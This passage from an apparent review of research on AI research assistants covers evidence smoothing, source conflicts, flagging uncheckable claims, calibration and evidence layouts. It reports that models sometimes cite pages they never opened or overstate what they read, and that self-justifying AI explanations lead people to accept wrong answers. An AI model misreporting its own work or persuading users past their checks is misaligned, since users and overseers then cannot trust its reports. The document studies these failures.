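| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 59–68% | 7–13% | 0.5% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55–73% | 12–23% | 74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | Not available |

Even in the best systems' reports, about a quarter of the main conclusions needed an important change. Gemini Deep Research did worst by a wide margin. It also wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents, but the number of documents doesn't seem to be the cause, because among reports by the same system, those with more citations were hardly more smoothed.

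On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited. In 45 of its 65 reports, it opened none of the pages it cited. It worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 100 words, which leaves little room for a study's limitations. On the other three benchmarks, it opened 9% to 13% of the pages it cited.

These rates are hard to compare between systems. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Claude may have seen much more text than the number of pages it opened suggests. QUEST opened most of the pages it cited, but a separate model read them and passed on only the extracts relevant to QUEST's search. This may be why QUEST still smoothed so much.

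#### Does reading the documents help?

A better test changes what one system reads. The researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the ResearcherBench questions under different conditions. In some conditions, the models received the full text of the documents they had originally cited, with web search off. In some, they were also told to state the conditions under which a result was shown, point out disagreements, avoid combining separate findings into stronger conclusions, and use conclusive language only where the sources clearly warranted it.

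| Condition | Luna: claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change alone helped somewhat, but together they removed more than half of the smoothed claims. This makes sense because a model can't report a limitation it hasn't seen, and it may leave one out unless asked. The main conclusions often stayed the same, with the necessary limits added. The reports also became 30% to 40% longer.

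#### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5's score was within one point of the first annotator's on 93% of the claims and identical on 56%. The second annotator agreed with the first only slightly more often, at 96% and 58%. But of the claims that GPT-5 scored at 3 or more, which marks a serious complaint, only 62% also received a 3 or more from the first annotator.

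The choice of judge also changes the results considerably. The table gives average scores for the three systems in this sample.

| Who scored the claims | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

The annotator and the model judges all ranked the systems in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The gap between Luna and Gemini Deep Research was larger in GPT-5's scores than in the annotator's. Favouritism towards another OpenAI model seems an unlikely explanation, because the gap was even larger in the scores from the Google and Anthropic judges.

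The sample is small, and both annotators helped write the paper. SmoothScore also covers only the documents a report cites, so a report that omits the main study against its conclusion could get a perfect score.

Some separate evidence suggests that the support and skeptic agents find useful material. When Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using only that material, their scores against expert-written marking criteria rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points. Revising with the full documents raised scores by 4.1 and 9.7 points, and revising with nothing new raised them by about one point or less. The collected evidence was also only a tenth to a fifth as long as the documents. A developer could therefore run the skeptic before the user sees the report and give its best findings to the writer.

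### Showing disagreement between sources

Sources often contradict each other outright. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of open-ended factual questions bring up contradictory evidence, even when the question is clear. Many existing measures count a claim as supported if any document supports it, even if others contradict it.

ConflictScore labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim, then reports the share of claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents. A second score shows how lopsided the disagreement is by averaging *c* / (*s* + *c*) over all claims, where *s* and *c* are the numbers of documents that support and contradict a claim. In 2,293 test cases where the claims and documents were given, the labelling found 90% of the conflicts and raised a false alarm in about 2% of the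 cases without one.

Asking models to be balanced had little effect. The researchers gave three models conflicting passages on 100 contentious questions and asked for short reports. Without detailed instructions, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports had evidence on both sides. With detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and note conflicts, the share fell to 50% for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose slightly for Qwen3-32B.

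This seems to contradict the SmoothScore experiment, where instructions helped a great deal once the models had the documents, but the two experiments used different measures. Suppose a report says, "One study found that the drug works. Another found that it doesn't." This is a fair account, but ConflictScore may split it into two claims and count both as conflicted. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why the detailed instructions appeared to help so little. The models were also smaller than those in the SmoothScore experiment.

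Telling a model about specific conflicts worked better than giving it general advice about evidence. On two-option questions designed to attract common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% correctly with search results. General advice raised this to 86.8%, and a list of detected conflicts raised it to 89.0%. On the questions where ConflictScore had found a conflict, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The other three models improved by 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

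Conflicts between sources can also mislead a model that counts sources instead of weighing them. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It changed its answer after finding several documents that described chewing it as illegal too. ConflictScore treats all sources equally, so it can't distinguish a dispute between experts from a correct source outnumbered by bad ones.

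When sources disagree, an assistant has to work out why before it decides what to show. Two pages may give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, because they date from different years, in which case the assistant can choose one figure and state the year. If one source is plainly unreliable, the assistant can ignore it, but should say so if the user is likely to come across the false claim. If credible sources really do disagree, the assistant should report the disagreement in its answer.

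An exception probably belongs in the same sentence as the conclusion, or the next one. "Everyone should be vaccinated" becomes accurate when the sentence adds an exception for people with severe allergies, but readers may miss that exception if it comes five paragraphs later. ConflictScore supports this only indirectly. It rewards a claim that includes its own exceptions, because documents on both sides then support part of the claim, but Liu and colleagues didn't test what readers notice.

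### A format for a checkable synthesis

The patterns of smoothing suggest that the assistant should state the scope of each main conclusion, the strongest evidence against it, and what would change it. Stating the scope restores conditions that were dropped from a result. Including the opposing evidence makes the conclusion less one-sided, and saying what would change it makes final-sounding language harder to write.

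Suppose the councillor asks how long LED street lamps usually take to pay for themselves, and the assistant reads reports from five towns. A smoothed answer might be, "LED street lamps pay for themselves within six years." The table shows a version that is easier to check.

| Part | What the assistant writes | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Replacing old sodium lamps with LEDs will probably pay for itself in four to six years. | Whether the other three parts justify it |
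| Scope | Four towns reported this. All of them replaced sodium lamps, and electricity was expensive at the time. | The passage for each town, and whether the user's own lamps are sodium |
| Strongest evidence against | A fifth town had already replaced half its lamps with efficient ones and expects to wait 11 years. | One page of that town's report |
| What would change it | If electricity became 25% cheaper, the range would be about five to eight years. | The calculation, and current prices |

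The councillor no longer has to read five reports to find the weak point. If the town's lamps are already fairly efficient, the fifth town is the best comparison, and the councillor can see this from a single page. They could not have seen it from the smoothed answer, even with a sound citation for each of the other four towns.

If a conclusion combines findings that nobody has tested together, the assistant should say so when it states the conclusion's scope. For example, one report may show that LEDs save electricity, and another that dimming lamps after midnight saves electricity. An assistant that adds the two savings together should state that no town in its sources did both. This matters because dimming saves less when the lamps already use little power.

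The four-part format suits the few conclusions that SmoothScore would extract, but using it for every sentence would make a report unreadable. An assistant can often fit all four parts into a short paragraph.

The assistant can also mislead users by choosing a weak objection, because a user who sees one counterargument may assume it is the best one available. It is safer to have a separate model search for objections, as SmoothScore's skeptic does, and to let it look beyond the documents the writer chose. The assistant should also say where it looked, because "no contrary evidence in these five reports" is a much weaker claim than "no contrary evidence".

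## Flagging claims that users cannot check

Users cannot check some claims because no document exists, they can't open it, or the only evidence is in the assistant's own logs. The assistant should tell them what is missing, since that determines what they can do next. The table gives suitable wording for six kinds of claim, using the earlier example of the councillor's street lamps.

| Kind of claim | Suitable wording | What the user can do |
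|---|---|---|
| No source found | "I found no source for the rumour that the loan scheme closes in March. I searched the government's website and last year's council newsletters." | Ask the department that runs the scheme |
| Source closed to the user | "A subscription-only market report, which you may not be able to open, gives an average price of £310 per lamp." | Ask someone with a subscription |
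| Recalled, with no document | "From memory, the lamps need cleaning every few years." | Search for maintenance advice |
| Prediction or judgement | "I expect lamp prices to keep falling, as they have for five years. A new import tariff could reverse that." | Judge the reasons |
| Negative or complete | "I found nothing about the effect of these lamps on bats in the 30 results I read, out of 412." | Read more of the results |
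| What the assistant did | "I read three of the towns' reports in full and only search excerpts from the other two." | Compare this with the log, if the product shows one |

A citation can make a prediction look more certain than it is. For example, citing a forecaster who expects prices to fall shows only that someone else agrees with the prediction. The user can check the evidence behind the forecast, so the assistant should cite that evidence.

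Models can also be wrong about what they did. The SmoothScore tests showed that models sometimes cite pages they never opened, and a model can just as easily write "I read all five reports" when it read three. Software should fill in such statements from the log.

### Negative claims and complete lists

One counterexample can refute a claim such as "no study has tested this" or "these are all the records", but confirming it requires a complete search. The assistant may not know that its search was incomplete.

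*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes this problem in a research assistant for the Pilsudski Institute in New York, which has a digitised archive of 17,807 documents. The assistant's date search fetched at most 20 documents, then printed "Found 20 document(s)". For 1920, the archive held 4,772 matches. The model received only the printed text, which did not indicate that there were another 4,752.

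Another tool searched within a document and reported "Searched the FULL text" even when it had read only the first million characters. In one transcript, the search term first appeared at character 1,000,072, and the tool found nothing.

Jeffries tested how much the wording mattered by giving Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro two versions of the same search results. Only one version stated the limits, as in "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents", and it usually told the model how to handle them. Jeffries also wrote a false answer for each case, such as a claim that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked three judge models whether the tool's output supported it.

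| What the original wording left out | False claims by assistants: original wording | False claims by assistants: clear wording | False answers accepted by judges: original wording | False answers accepted by judges: clear wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool searched only part of the document | 120 of 120 | 9 of 120 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The list of results was incomplete | 74 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
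| The page number was an estimate | 120 of 120 | 24 of 120 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The number identified a document, not a scan | 120 of 120 | 113 of 120 | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The count of 74 false claims about incomplete lists probably understates how often users would be misled. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote "The search found 20 documents", which the grading rules allowed because the search did find 20. But a user who had asked how many documents the archive holds from 1920 would probably take 20 as the answer.

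Judges needed both the missing facts and the right question to catch these errors. Jeffries had two judges assess each of 46 false answers that assistants had written about partial searches and incomplete lists. The table shows how often the judges accepted the answers.

| Question to the judge | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
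| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A developer who checks answers only against the tool's output will therefore miss most of these errors. It is better to make the tool report what it searched and how many results it left out.

Jeffries built the cases from known defects, so the rates don't measure how often such errors happen in normal use. The assistants also couldn't search again, though they could in a real product. Because the clear version combined facts with instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether the facts alone would have been enough.

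Clear wording barely helped with the last kind of error. The user asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number, so the right answer was that no scan number was available. Only seven of the 120 answers said this, even though the clear version labelled the number as a document number. Almost every document number in the archive is also a valid scan number for an unrelated item, so a user who follows the wrong number will see a real page. Jeffries recommends having software enforce the distinction between the two kinds of number.

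When the tool reports a total, the assistant should include it: "The archive has 4,772 documents with an indexed date in 1920. I read the first 20." The total leaves out undated documents, and the assistant should say so if they might matter.

When the total number of relevant studies is unknown, an assistant can roughly estimate how many it missed by comparing two different searches. Suppose one search finds 40 studies and another finds 30, with 24 in both. The second search found 24 of the first search's 40, or 60%. If the searches are independent, the second also found about 60% of all the relevant studies, so the total is about 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together, the searches found 46 different studies, so about four are missing. Two searches of the same database usually miss the same studies, which makes this estimate of the number missing too low. The assistant could write, "I found 46 studies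 and probably missed at least a few."

### Claims about how a discovery was made

Sometimes only one party to a dispute has the evidence. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude agents working "with only high-level direction from our scientists" found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. The new system's function is still unknown.

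Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, questioned this account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

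Other biologists can look for the enzyme system in DNA data, and the Copenhagen team's chat history could show what it shared and when. But outsiders would need the agents' instructions and logs to know how closely people had guided the agents. They would also need Anthropic's training records to rule out any influence from the chats. The match between the findings doesn't prove such influence, because two groups can make the same discovery independently.

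An assistant should therefore say who claims what about how the discovery happened. For example, it could write, "Anthropic says its agents found the system with little human direction. A biologist whose team had shared similar work with Claude doubts this, and I found no public record that settles it."

A citation alone would not be enough. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) appeared in Smithsonian magazine a day after the Irish Times article. Its summary called the work a major advance "because the A.I. made this discovery mostly on its own". If an assistant repeated this and cited the magazine, the source would support the claim, but the user wouldn't learn that anyone disputed it.

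### Wording that changes what users do

A flag helps only if users act on it. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately. They relied less on its wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

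Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is some reason to prefer the first person, but it doesn't prove that impersonal hedges fail. "It's not clear" also suggests that experts don't know, while "I'm not sure" leaves open that a doctor or a better search could answer the question. An assistant that simply couldn't find the answer should therefore use the first person.

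Hedging can also make people doubt correct answers, so an assistant should hedge more often when it is wrong than when it is right. How well it can do this depends on how well it can judge its own reliability.

### Calibration

An assistant is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the claims it calls 70% likely should be true. An assistant can also state its confidence in words if those words have fixed meanings. ICD 203, a directive for US intelligence analysts, defines "likely" as a 55–80% chance and "almost certainly" as 95–99%.

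Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims and uses three of the directive's terms. Someone later finds out which claims were true.

| Wording | Claims | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certainly" | 60 | 57 | 3 | 95% |
| "Likely" | 30 | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| "Roughly even chance" | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| All claims | 100 | 83 | 17 | 83% |

This assistant is calibrated, because each share falls within the range for its wording. If only 48 of the first 60 claims (80%) had been true, the assistant would have been overconfident.

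Now suppose a second assistant makes the same claims but gives each an 83% chance of being true. It is also calibrated, but its users can't tell which claims are doubtful. A user with time to check 40 claims can use the first assistant's wording to pick the 40 least certain, which include 14 of the 17 errors. A user of the second assistant has to pick 40 at random and will find about seven. An assistant's confidence therefore has to vary from claim to claim, as well as match its accuracy on average.

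Developers can measure an assistant's calibration on questions with known answers, but not on claims that nobody can check or predictions about 2040, where calibration matters most. They have to assume that the assistant's confidence is about as reliable on those claims, and that assumption may be wrong. A model that is good at judging how well it remembers capital cities might still be bad at judging whether its search missed a study.

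### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 has a section on expressing uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, the assistant should mention uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does. The greater the uncertainty and the harm from a wrong answer, the more important it is to mention it. The document ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
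2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI's ranking of answers discourages both hedging everything and guessing freely. A right answer ranks higher when the assistant states it plainly than when it hedges, and even a hedged wrong answer ranks below no answer. OpenAI also wants the assistant to reduce its uncertainty before hedging. For example, if a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the assistant should search for a current estimate instead of giving an old census figure.

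Another example is the MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a program calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may remember it correctly. If a user asks for the hash of "gremlin", the recommended reply is that the assistant isn't sure and that the user should run a dedicated tool. A wrong hash counts as a violation even if the assistant says "I believe" first, which is sensible because a nearly correct hash is useless.

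OpenAI recommends rounding uncertain numbers or giving a range. An assistant can write that 100–150 species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but not that 127 did, because exact figures tend to look as if someone has checked them.

By default, the assistant should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "if my information is up to date", and give percentages only on request. These phrases suit conversation, but "I think" could mean anything from 55% to 95% confidence, which makes calibration hard to measure. For long research reports, a few terms like those in ICD 203 seem better, and the assistant could define them once at the start.

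According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification matters here because users often include an uncheckable claim in their question. A councillor who asks how to apply before the loan scheme closes in March needs to know that the assistant found no source for that date.

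### What flags cost

A notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes is accurate, but it doesn't tell users which claims to check. Giving every claim an 83% chance of being true has the same weakness. The notice may help people the first time they use the product, and it may give the company some legal protection.

Specific flags can also become too common. If an assistant flags 40 of the 60 claims in a report, a user with time for ten checks still has to guess which ten matter. People who repeatedly find flagged claims correct will probably start to ignore the flags. An assistant can save flags for claims that might change the user's decision, as OpenAI's rule of thumb implies. One flag can also cover several claims with the same weakness, such as "All prices below are from 2024."

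Flags may also lead users to trust everything else too much. Suppose nine of the 60 claims (15%) are wrong, and the assistant flags 12 claims, including six of the wrong ones. The other 48 contain three errors (about 6%), so users are right to trust them more. But users who assume someone has verified every unflagged claim will miss those three errors.

Bad flags do more harm. If the assistant chose the 12 flagged claims at random, the other 48 would still have an error rate of about 15%, but users might trust them as much as before. Developers should therefore measure the error rates of both flagged and unflagged claims. They should also explain in the product what the absence of a flag means, for example by stating "Software matched every unflagged number to its source," if that is true.

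### When to leave the claim out

It is often best to replace an uncheckable claim with a narrower one that a source supports. For example, an assistant that can't confirm that LEDs cut electricity bills by 60% everywhere can report that they did so in one town, if a source shows this. If no source supports a narrower claim, the assistant has to either flag the original claim or leave it out.

Let *r* be the chance that the claim is right, *G* the user's gain from having it if it is right, and *L* the user's loss from relying on it if it is wrong. Including the claim is worthwhile on average when

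*r* × *G* > (1 − *r*) × *L*, or equivalently *r* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the assistant half-remembers that a supplier stocks the right lamps. Mentioning the supplier saves the councillor £50 worth of searching if the memory is right, but costs £450 in a wasted trip if it is wrong. The assistant should therefore mention the supplier only if it is at least 90% sure, since 450 / (50 + 450) = 0.9.

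Suppose the assistant half-remembers a report that one type of lamp overheats. A correct warning might prevent £4,950 of damage, while a false one costs the councillor a £50 phone call. The warning is worth including if it has more than a 1% chance of being right, but a rule that removed all doubtful claims would remove it.

A flag reduces *L* if it makes the user more careful, but it does nothing for people who never see it. Someone who copies a sentence from an AI report into a slide may leave out the flag. For claims that people are likely to repeat, such as a striking statistic or an accusation against a named person, the assistant should assume that some readers will not see the flag.

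The assistant shouldn't silently leave out something the user asked for. If a councillor asks when a loan scheme closes and the assistant has only a guess, it can withhold the date, but it has to say it couldn't find one. Otherwise, the councillor may assume there is no deadline.

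## Presenting evidence so that users catch errors

An assistant that has found its passages, marked its claims and flagged the doubtful ones still has to decide what to put on the screen. Controlled experiments can help, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. They show people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers, vary what appears beside them, and measure:

- *time*, how long people take over each answer
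- *acceptance*, the share of answers that people accept
- *errors caught*, the share of wrong answers that people reject.

Many papers emphasise *overall accuracy*, the share of all answers that people judge correctly. It can be high even when people miss most of the errors.

### A document, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, asked 162 members of the public to check information that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened species. Each article had five entries, such as the study's location and its main finding. The researchers had the model make about 30% of the entries plausible but incorrect. For example, one entry gave the location of a study in Scotland as Alberta, Canada.

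A button beside each entry opened one kind of evidence. A third of the participants got the full article, a third got the three paragraphs that best matched the entry's wording, and a third got an explanation written by a language model.

| Measure | Full document | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
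| Acceptance | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

People who saw explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right. Judged only on speed and accuracy, explanations would still look like the best choice, because they were the fastest and the differences in accuracy are not statistically significant.

The share of errors caught follows from these averages. Let *c* be the share of right answers that people accept, and *d* the share of wrong answers that they reject. Since 70% of the answers are right and 30% are wrong,

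accuracy = 0.7*c* + 0.3*d*

acceptance = 0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *d*).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *c* and leaves accuracy − acceptance = 0.6*d* − 0.3, so

*d* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6.

For the full document, this gives (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 74%. The same calculation gives about 81% for the passages and 41% for the explanation. The next table shows the results for 100 answers.

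| Outcome | Full document | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 59 | 69 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong answers caught | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong answers missed | 8 | 6 | 18 |

These figures are approximate because they assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group, but they are consistent with the researchers' own tests on the wrong answers. In those tests, the explanation group did significantly worse than both the passages group (by 1.78 standard deviations) and the full-document group (by 1.18).

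Overall accuracy hides this difference because most of the answers were right. Someone who accepted every answer without looking would score 70%. The explanation group accepted nearly all the right answers, which made up for most of the errors it missed. The problem would be even harder to see in a product with fewer errors. If only 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, overall accuracy would be 95% with explanations and 84% with passages, but people with explanations would still miss about three in five errors.

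The participants seem not to have noticed, since average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in every group. Those who saw explanations had more trust in the AI system that had extracted the facts (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who saw the full document and 4.3 for those who saw the passages).

At these speeds, checking 100 answers takes about 55 minutes with passages and 42 with explanations. People using explanations therefore save 13 minutes but miss 12 more errors. The times cover only answers that people judged correctly, so the real totals would differ somewhat.

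The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. The prompt told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes argued that the answer was wrong. But the instructions told participants that the model was a different AI that would check the answer. They may have mistaken a defense of the answer for an impartial check, and a model that tried to find mistakes might mislead people less. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about asking a chatbot to explain its own answer.

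The passages may also be less useful for checking entries that combine several parts of the article. For simple entries, such as a location, the type of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For combined entries, such as a list of threats to the animal, people were most accurate with the full document. They did significantly better with it than with explanations, but not significantly better than with passages after correction for multiple comparisons. This analysis was exploratory, but the advantage of the full document makes sense because three paragraphs can't show that a list is complete.

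### Explanations make people agree

Two other experiments compare explanations with sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult two-option questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, three links, both, or neither.

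Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to each judge 20 claims that had been written to fool readers. One group saw ChatGPT's explanations of whether the claims were true, and the verdicts in these were right 78% of the time. Another group saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, and others saw both or only the claim. People took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs, but their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 74% and 73%.

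The table separates the cases where the AI system was right from those where it was wrong. The figures for Irons and colleagues come from the calculation above.

| Experiment | What people saw | Correct judgements when the AI was right | Correct judgements when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Full document | 91% | 74% |
| | Three passages | 84% | 81% |
| | Explanation | 98% | 41% |
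| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| | Links | 73% | 32% |
| | Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| | Links and explanation | 80% | 23% |
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| | Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| | Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| | Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The tasks differ too much to compare scores across the three experiments. For example, Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. But in all three, people with explanations did better than people with source material when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. Explanations seem to work mainly by making people agree with the AI.

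Adding an explanation to the sources also seems to reduce the share of errors people catch, which fell from 32% to 23% in one experiment and from 54% to 43% in the other. The second result is less certain because the groups had 16 people each. People who saw the explanation and the sources took 2.7 minutes per claim, which suggests that they read the source passages, and most said they based their judgements on the passages.

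The links helped even though people seldom opened them. Participants clicked on a source in about 26% of the cases where there was one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked caught the error 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still missed nearly two thirds of the errors, even though the links led to real and relevant pages. Worse links might not help at all. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues described earlier, even random citations raised people's trust.

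People caught 30% of the errors when the fictional assistant's explanation contradicted itself, and 17% when it was consistent. In one case, the assistant said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and those three questions may have been easier. But in the experiment by Si and colleagues, too, participants who overruled a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. An explanation that includes the figures behind its conclusion therefore gives users a better chance of catching an error than one that only sounds plausible.

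*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports much the same result for sentences from real chatbot answers. Raters saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. Showing its reasoning, verdict and confidence led to overreliance. Showing only the search results and selected quotations helped raters when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. But as the raters improved with practice, even the quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made their ratings worse.

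### When an explanation makes checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation describes the AI system's actual reasoning.

If an AI system says only that there is a way through a maze, a person has to solve the maze to confirm it. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. Highlighting the words that led the system to call a film review positive doesn't help in the same way, because the person still has to read the review to know whether it is positive.

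Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies and asked whether people working with an AI system did better than either the people or the system alone. People with the system did better in all five cases where its explanation let them verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did better when they saw only the system's recommendation and confidence.

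Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, which weakens their argument because it is easy to conclude in hindsight that an explanation that worked must have been checkable. The experiment by Irons and colleagues is a fairer test because it came later, and its results fit the theory. People can check an entry against a paragraph from the article, but if they are given an explanation, they still need the article to check it.

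The theory also shows that the right evidence depends on the claim. Suppose the maze has three exits, and the system says which one is nearest. Drawing the path to that exit is no longer enough, because another might be shorter. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, if an assistant tells a councillor that one supplier sells the cheapest street lamps, the councillor needs to see that supplier's price beside the other suppliers' prices.

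Even with better evidence, people may not be more accurate than the AI system. Participants in Si and colleagues' study would have scored 78% by accepting all of ChatGPT's verdicts, more than they scored with either its explanations or the passages.

### Arguments for and against

If one-sided explanations make people agree too readily, showing them both sides might help. Si and colleagues tested this by giving another group two explanations from ChatGPT, one of why the claim was true and one of why it was false.

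| What people saw | Correct judgements when the one-sided explanation was right | Correct judgements when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |

Arguing both sides reduced overreliance a great deal but also made people doubt correct verdicts. If an assistant were right about 90 claims in 100 and people behaved as they did in this study, presenting both arguments would help them catch about two more of the ten errors but lead them to misjudge about 13 more of the 90 correct claims. Presenting both arguments is worthwhile only if missing an error does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a correct claim. People's overall accuracy would be higher with both arguments only if the assistant were right less than 60% of the time.

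Showing users arguments for and against a claim can mislead them, because a language model can argue well for something false. One claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated this as a fact from Wikipedia when arguing for the claim, and correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. Some participants believed the false argument. In about 42% of cases, participants said they decided based on which argument was more convincing, and nothing on the screen let them look up the ranking.

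The finding that opposing arguments reduce overreliance has other support. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites three earlier works in which explanations that gave evidence for alternatives reduced it. But the Wikipedia passages protected people against errors about as well as opposing arguments did, and the results for correct verdicts were no worse. It is probably better to show opposing evidence in the sources' own words, without adding arguments.

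*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for checking answers about scientific research. When the user clicks on a sentence in an answer, the system splits it into separate claims. For each claim, a bar shows how many excerpts from the cited papers support or contradict it. The user can read the excerpts there, then open the paper at the highlighted passage. If an excerpt relies on another paper, the user can often view that paper's text as well.

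Fifteen students, most of them doctoral or medical, used the prototype for ten minutes on one claim and a chat tool for asking questions about papers on another. They then rewrote each claim from memory to match the evidence. An expert who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average grade of 4.0 with the prototype and 2.9 with the chat tool. Eight participants included evidence on both sides, six of them with the prototype. One said that with the chat tool, users had to think of questions from the opposing side themselves. The study was small and tested all the features together, and only seven of the 15 participants looked at the opposing excerpts, so the excerpts may not account for most of the difference.

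### Where to put the evidence

Evidence can appear beside the claim, below the answer or behind a click. *Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four layouts in a study of 372 people. Each person wrote a short essay with a chatbot's help on a policy question, such as whether the US should provide universal health care. Every layout used the same source cards, which showed a title, a website name and a short extract. Clicking on a citation or card opened the source.

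| Layout | Where the cards appeared | Sources opened per person | Total time reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a pop-up over the citation | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | Below each answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Aligned sidebar | Beside the citation, moving with the text | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

People exchanged about five rounds of messages with the chatbot and opened less than one source per round in every layout. They opened the most sources with the collapsible list, which hid the extracts, possibly because people often learned enough from the extracts when the layout showed them. If so, a layout that reduces clicks may be working well, and a company that judges layouts by clicks would choose the wrong one.

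The layout had no significant effect on trust, and it affected essay scores only in combination with the number of citations. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the collapsible list when there were few citations, and higher when there were many. Based on He and Liu's estimates, the two layouts would score equally at about 18 citations over the whole conversation, although rounding alone means that point could be anywhere from 14 to 24. He and Liu suggest that the sidebar acts as an external memory, which is useful when there is a lot to keep track of.

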